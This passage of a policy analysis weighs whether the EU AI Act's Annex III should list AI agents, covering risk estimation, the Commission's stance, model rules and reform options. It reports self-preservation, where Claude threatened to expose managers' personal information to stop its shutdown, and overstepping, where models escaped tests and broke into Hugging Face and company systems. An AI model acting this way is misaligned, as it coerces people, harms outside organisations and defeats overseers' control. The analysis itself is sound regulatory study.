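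| Recorded harm or serious concern | The first review mentions no such agents | Not yet |
| Potential extent of harm | Most losses are small, but one fault could affect many homes | Partly |
| Dependence on the result | Users can arrange their own contracts | No |
| Imbalance of power with the deployer | There may be no deployer | Unclear |
| Reversibility | A refund is easy, but a week without heating is not reversible | Partly |
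| Benefits | It could cut bills and help people who struggle with forms | No |
| Existing legal protection | Consumer and payment law already help | No, where that protection works |

The entry on deployers shows that the Act fits household agents poorly. Household users are not deployers, so the Commission would often have no deployer to compare the consumer with. Listing the use would still place duties on the agent's provider, but no deployer would have to supervise or suspend the agent. However, if a bank or an energy company runs the agent for its customers, the company may be the deployer.

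Existing protection is also incomplete. EU law generally lets consumers withdraw from an online contract within 14 days, and banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But if a user gives an agent permission to pay bills and it pays the wrong one, the bank may argue that the user authorised the payment. The Commission would have to establish how well these rules work for agents before giving them much weight. It could not count the user's right to sue for damages, which Article 7(2) excludes from the measures of redress.

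### Whether the risk is equivalent

The criteria do not produce a score, so the Commission must decide whether the agent's risk equals that of a listed use. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that no official document sets out a method for calculating risk, and examines how each part of the definition could be measured.

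The probability of harm depends on what one counts. If an agent makes a harmful error in one payment out of 10,000, the chance of harm is 0.01% for each payment, but about 3% a year for a household that makes 300 payments a year. A million such households would experience around 30,000 errors a year. A provider could truthfully quote the first figure and a consumer group the last. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several definitions, which would stop either side from choosing the most convenient one.

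Severity is harder to compare. The simplest way to combine it with probability is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible harm, *P*(*E*) its probability and *s*(*E*) its severity. If the 30,000 errors cost €40 each, the total is €1.2 million a year. Being wrongly refused credit because of a biased score has no similar price, and the Commission accepted in its impact assessment for the Act that effects on fundamental rights have no monetary value.

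The paper suggests ranking harms instead, on a coarse scale from low to very high. A €40 overcharge would rank low, and losing heating in winter would rank high, close to the harms point 5 already addresses. A ranking makes the comparison possible, but it does not show whether 30,000 overcharges outweigh 50 homes without heating.

The Commission could consider severity first and estimate probability only for harms above a set level of severity. It would then disregard the overcharges, however many there were, and concentrate on the lost heating. If it started with probability instead, it might disregard the loss of heating because it is rare. The paper argues that the Act implies putting severity first, because the Act bans some practices whatever the probability of harm and lists only uses with serious effects.

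That approach to adding to Annex III is sensible, but Article 7 does not require it. The article sets no order for its criteria, and the Commission claims some discretion in weighing them. The paper also proposes weighing the burden of regulation on providers. Article 7(2) mentions the benefits of a system but not the cost of compliance, although the general EU principle of proportionality gives the Commission reason to consider it.

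The article also does not make clear which listed use a new use should be compared with. It refers to the risk posed by "the high-risk AI systems already referred to in Annex III", and those risks vary widely. The most workable reading is that a new use must match the risk of at least one listed use, preferably in the same area. For this agent, the closest listed use is the credit check that decides whether a household can get an electricity contract. Both can leave a home without power, but the company imposes the credit check, whereas the consumer chooses the agent and can stop using it.

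The narrower proposal therefore passes the test on areas but would probably fail the one on equivalent risk today, for lack of evidence. Records of households losing power, housing or bank accounts because of such agents could change that, but providers have little reason to collect them. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a method that makes a system look safer. In one of their examples, a firm gathers little data, observes no harm and reports a zero probability of harm. The Commission would need complaints from consumers, or figures from banks and energy companies, to check such a claim.

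The original proposal, covering all payments and contracts, fails at the first step because most of what consumers buy is not an essential service. More evidence of harm would not change that. The Parliament and the Council would have to widen point 5 or create a new area, such as one for agents that act on behalf of consumers.

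## Arguments for and against revising Annex III for agents

An agent falls outside Annex III if its purpose matches none of the listed uses, however capable it is. Critics argue that the harm an agent causes often depends less on its purpose than on which tools it can use and how freely it can use them. The Commission answers that the Act already covers agents and that separate rules address dangerous capabilities in the underlying models.

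Most published criticism concerns the Act as a whole and does not include draft entries for Annex III. Supporters of new entries therefore have to build part of their case from arguments made for other reforms.

### Harm that has little to do with purpose

An office agent that can send messages, delete files and pay invoices by itself could do much more damage than one that can only prepare drafts for a person to send. Yet neither is high-risk if its documentation limits it to email, scheduling and drafting and rules out all high-risk uses.

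*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment that shows how such access can lead to harm. Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated firm's email. Claude found emails showing that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Handling email is not a use listed in Annex III, so describing the agent's purpose more precisely would not have made it high-risk. The simulation shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often agents do so in real offices.

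Desmarais (2026), a journalist at Euronews, reports a broader test by Aithos, a Dutch non-profit. Aithos put 12 models that power agents through scenarios based on the AI Act and data protection law. The best model, a version of Claude Opus, complied in only 54% of cases. This result is weak support for expanding Annex III because the scenarios tested compliance with rules the EU already has.

Agents also combine areas that Annex III treats separately. Suppose a family asks an agent to organise a move to another city. The agent compares schools, applies for a flat, opens a bank account and fills in a claim for child benefit. The task touches education and several essential services, but the agent works for the family, not the school, the bank or the benefits office, so its use is not one that Annex III lists. If it attaches medical records to the flat application, the harm comes from moving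 information between parts of the task.

Defenders of the current list can reply that this is a matter for data protection law, since the AI Act leaves most questions about personal data to that law. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that division but points out that data protection impact assessments work best when a firm knows in advance which data it will use and why. This is hard to know when an agent chooses its own steps.

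Annex III also omits many consumer, financial and cybersecurity tasks. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Those losses were trivial, but an agent with the same weaknesses could ruin somebody if it managed their savings, and Annex III does not list that use. It also does not list finding security flaws in a customer's computer network, although an agent sold for that task could do serious damage if it attacked the wrong network.

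Other laws already regulate some of what agents do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* matches particular agent actions to the EU legislation each one triggers, and the AI Act is only part of that legislation. Supporters of revision can accept this and still argue that Annex III should change. A right to a refund, for example, helps after the money has been lost, whereas the high-risk duties would require the provider to test the agent before selling it.

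### A problem of fit rather than scope

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, examines five problems and argues in detail that the Act suits agents badly. The paper calls this a problem of "regulatory fit". The Act applies to agents, but it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between a few known firms.

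| Problem | What the Act mainly offers | The authors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy, robustness and consistency | Many tasks have no single right answer |
| Misuse | Cybersecurity and safeguards in the model | Safeguards catch one harmful request better than a long series of innocent-looking steps |
| Privacy | Data governance and impact assessments | Both work best when data and purposes are known in advance |
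| Equity | Bias checks and fundamental rights assessments | Assessments are occasional, and many private deployers are exempt |
| Oversight | Human overseers and a way to stop the system | People may be unable to follow or reverse what an agent does |

Their example for performance is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is "correct" and an accuracy score means little. The provider could still measure how often the agent breaks the city's rules, so this objection is strongest for choices that the rules leave open.

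The paper also cites pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded and raised margins. Tests of a single algorithm could easily have missed this, because the harm arose from how the algorithms reacted to each other. Annex III also misses such interactions, because it classifies each system by its purpose, and setting petrol prices is an ordinary commercial purpose that it does not list.

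Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures the provider specifies. One criticism, that deployers do not have to carry out those measures, therefore goes too far.

The paper also argues that providers have too much freedom to classify their own systems. It cites a March 2023 study of 106 AI uses, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The Act's text was not yet final then, so the share may be lower now. The paper's own examples are an agent for on-the-job training and a legal agent that analyses leasing contracts during a court case. The legal agent is easier to classify than the paper suggests, because the Commission's draft excludes tools that lawyers use on behalf of a party.

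These five objections make it harder to argue for a longer list, because adding an agent to Annex III would subject it to the same rules on accuracy, data and oversight that the paper describes as unsuitable. A supporter can fairly reply that imperfect duties are better than none, since even a crude accuracy test would make a provider examine its agent before release. But a supporter who argues this way accepts that a longer list would not solve most of the problems in the paper. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt want lawmakers to look beyond refining the current legislation and to build up regulators' expertise and capacity, and they do not ask for new entries.

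### Why the Commission sees no gap in coverage

The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply to agents.

There is a good argument for keeping Annex III as a list of uses instead of adding a special class for agents. An employer can rank applicants with an agent or a conventional program, and a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm either way. A list of uses treats both tools alike, and it will not go out of date when developers stop calling their products agents. A special class would need a legal definition of "agent", a term that people use inconsistently. It would also tempt providers to sell the same software as a "workflow assistant" to avoid the class.

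The Act covers agents, as the Commission argues, but it places few duties on the provider of an agent that is not high-risk. The provider must comply with the bans, support its staff's AI literacy and, where the agent talks to people or generates content, meet the transparency rules. None of these duties requires the provider to test whether the agent pays the right bill. Critics can therefore accept the Commission's reading of the definitions and still argue that the Act fits agents poorly.

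The Commission could also still change its position. It says it will consider strategies for the risks agents pose "if need be", and it has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The remark was about security at leading developers, not about whether Annex III lists the right uses.

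### How far the rules on models can replace a longer list

The strongest reason to leave Annex III alone is that the Act regulates dangerous capabilities elsewhere. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice that most of them follow names four risks that they must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
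- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The code also requires providers to test a model in realistic conditions, including as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time. This addresses the complaint that Annex III leaves out what an agent can do. Regulating models is also efficient, because one safeguard in a model can protect the users of thousands of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* itself describes the model rules as the Act's most significant response to agents that perform badly.

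The same paper explains where these rules fall short. The code gives little guidance on controlling an agent once it is running, and it does not cover model-level emergency stops. Its safeguards are weaker against an agent that drifts towards a harmful strategy over many steps than against one that carries out a single dangerous request. A model provider also cannot foresee every tool and permission that another firm will add.

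The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models cover only the most advanced ones. A small firm might build a debt collection agent on an ordinary model, and the agent might send threatening messages to people who owe nothing. Because the model poses no systemic risk and debt collection is not a use listed in Annex III, neither the model rules nor the high-risk rules require the firm to assess this danger before release. A new Annex III entry for debt collection would add that requirement, which the model rules cannot do.

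The code is voluntary. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act but can choose its own methods. Uuk reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, including The Future Society, together with researchers and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market, but they do not ask for a longer list of high-risk uses.

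### Autonomy as a reason for stricter rules

Lawmakers could instead make autonomy itself a ground for high-risk status, but this would catch many harmless tools. An agent that renames holiday photos unsupervised is highly autonomous, but it is unlikely to do anything worse than mislabel them. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter can seriously damage someone's career even though it may have almost no autonomy. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much autonomy is too much, since the Act defines all AI systems as having some.

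Access to tools would be a better trigger, because it is more closely tied to the harm. A provider can usually tell whether its agent is able to move money, delete records or operate machinery. But customers often connect the tools themselves. A provider might sell an agent that can only read files, and a customer might then link it to a company bank account. A rule based on tools would therefore have to place duties on customers as well.

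The EU's own advisers have given some support to stricter treatment of autonomy. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and that regulation should evolve in step with the technology. They say low-risk applications may progress faster, but "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse" deployments need more rigorous testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

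Supporters of revision can cite the word "or", because it makes high autonomy a reason for caution even where a use is not high-risk. Opponents can cite the rest of the advice, which stresses implementing and enforcing the existing AI Act and warns against weakening it. The two groups also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

Their recommendation would be hard to turn directly into a new Annex III entry because it concerns deployments, while Annex III classifies a system before anybody deploys it. An entry that required both high autonomy and consequences that are hard to reverse would be more workable and would exclude the photo agent. An agent that transfers a house deposit without asking would meet both conditions.

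### The politics after the Omnibus

Opponents of revision can also point out that lawmakers have just reduced the burden of the high-risk rules. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes the postponement as part of the EU's programme to simplify its digital rules. Adding agents to Annex III before its duties have started would work against that simplification. Providers would also have to prepare for new duties while most of the technical standards are missing.

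The point about timing is fair, but the same deal also added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images. Lawmakers were therefore willing to address a harm they considered serious even while simplifying the rules.

Governments also resisted a much larger cut. Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws in Annex I to Section B, where few of the Act's rules apply directly. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded that the idea had no support among the member states. Its negotiators warned that the change would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. In the end, only machinery was moved to Section B. Their opposition to the larger cut does not show that governments wanted to extend the high-risk class.

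Business groups have mostly argued for a narrower high-risk class. BSA objects to the treatment of broadly marketed agents. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry wants autonomy taken into account so that tools under human supervision can avoid high-risk status, whereas the critics want autonomy to lead to more duties.

Members of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act have concentrated on the most advanced models. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them. He also wants clearer rules, backed by fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member, is more open to changing the law, but for a reason unrelated to Annex III.

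### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

Lagodinsky's concern arises from several incidents in 2026 in which AI developers' agents got into other organisations' systems during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test.

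The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By early December, it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies.

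The legal dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models from the Act before they go on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. A Commission official disagreed, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

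The Commission has offered two other explanations. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, which it would assess case by case. It told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If the duties apply from the first day of training, a developer could breach them even if the model never escapes, whereas under the anonymous official's explanation a breach depends on the escape.

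The argument that the Act covers a model's whole life has the best support in the Act's text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The Commission also appears to apply this view in practice. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report required under the Act about a separate incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with the software platform RubyGems.

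Article 2(8) remains a serious obstacle to the Commission's case, because it expressly covers models and contains no exception for escapes. Its exception for real-world testing fits poorly, because nobody planned these escapes as tests. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system complies. The Commission's case is therefore stronger if the company later released the model than if the model never left development.

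The AI Office's remedies are also limited. Scannell told MLex that fines are the strongest measure it can take and that it cannot restrict models, though he seems to be wrong about restrictions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and Article 93 supports him. But the Commission cannot recall a model that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could instead clarify which safeguards they may demand, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

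### Whether a longer Annex III would have applied

A new entry in Annex III would almost certainly not have covered these tests. Article 2(8) limits the scope of the whole Act, including Annex III, so adding to the list cannot bring excluded activities under the Act. For example, an entry for "AI systems intended to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks" would have bound a company that sold such an agent, but not one that was still testing it.

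Even without Article 2(8), the duties for uses listed in Annex III would not yet have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because they start only in December 2027. Annex III also classifies systems by their intended purpose, and OpenAI did not specify such a break-in as a use for its models. A provider can describe its agent's purpose honestly and completely without mentioning an accident that happens later.

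Annex III might matter before a product goes on sale in one situation, when the developer uses the system itself. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. If a developer has finished testing a security agent and its European staff use it every day to check the company's own network, the agent is arguably in service. If Annex III listed that cybersecurity use, the high-risk duties could then apply. This argument does not extend to a model still being tested, and it may fail if the company uses the system solely for scientific research.

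An Annex III entry could also help later customers. A provider that wanted to sell the agent would have to consider what went wrong in testing as part of its risk management, and show that it had reduced the danger. But this benefit would come after the incidents that prompted the demand for reform.

Lagodinsky's proposal is more relevant. He wants the Commission to explain soon how it interprets the testing exclusion, and says the Act would need updating if a broad reading is correct. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act already rules out a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That aim is sensible, but a developer facing a fine will question whether the wording of Article 2(8) achieves it.

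### What each reform would catch

Some of the reforms below are public proposals, and others are possible responses to the criticism. They address different problems, so lawmakers could adopt more than one.

| Reform | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| New use in an existing area | Agents sold for one sensitive task, such as paying for essential services | Most shopping and security agents |
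| New area | Consumer or cybersecurity agents more broadly | Harm outside the agent's purpose |
| Autonomy or tool access as a trigger | Powerful agents with any purpose | Harmful tools with little autonomy, unless Annex III still lists them |
| Size of the developer as a trigger | Agents from the largest companies | Capable agents from small firms |
| Guidelines on agents | Listed uses that providers overlook | Every unlisted use |
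| Reliance on the model rules | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Harm from the way a firm sets up an ordinary model |
| A clearer testing exclusion | Agents that escape during tests | Agents already on sale |

The first reform, adding a use within an existing area, is the only addition to Annex III that the Commission can make by itself under *Article 7*. It suits harms that are easy to name in advance, but it would not cover the office agent that threatens its managers, because "handling email" could not sensibly be listed as a high-risk use. Adding a new area would require legislation, and an agent's classification would still depend on the provider's stated purpose.

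A trigger based on the developer would remove that dependence. *Regulating AI Agents* discusses recent laws in California and New York that place heavier duties on large developers instead of classifying each system. Regulators can identify a large developer more easily than they can predict what an agent will do. However, the small firm's debt collection agent would again not be covered, and *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the two laws for this reason.

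Guidelines on agents would be the quickest reform, since they need no change in the law. They could settle whether an agent that hires plumbers for households is evaluating workers, or how a provider should describe the limits on an agent with fifty tools. The Act's Advisory Forum is considering whether to work on agents. One of its two new chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, comes from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which has already pressed the Commission about customers who repurpose general systems. But guidelines can only interpret Annex III, so an agent that manages savings would remain outside it.

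Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt most want regulators to have more capacity. They would gather the information that firms already supply under the Act in one body, such as the AI Office, and rely less on one-off reports and more on continuous monitoring of how agents behave in use. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Pay is an obstacle to hiring. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, senior technical posts at the AI Office pay the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

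Hiring more experts could produce the evidence the Commission needs before it adds a use to Annex III, since providers of unlisted agents generally do not have to report the harm their agents cause. It would not place any new duties on those providers.
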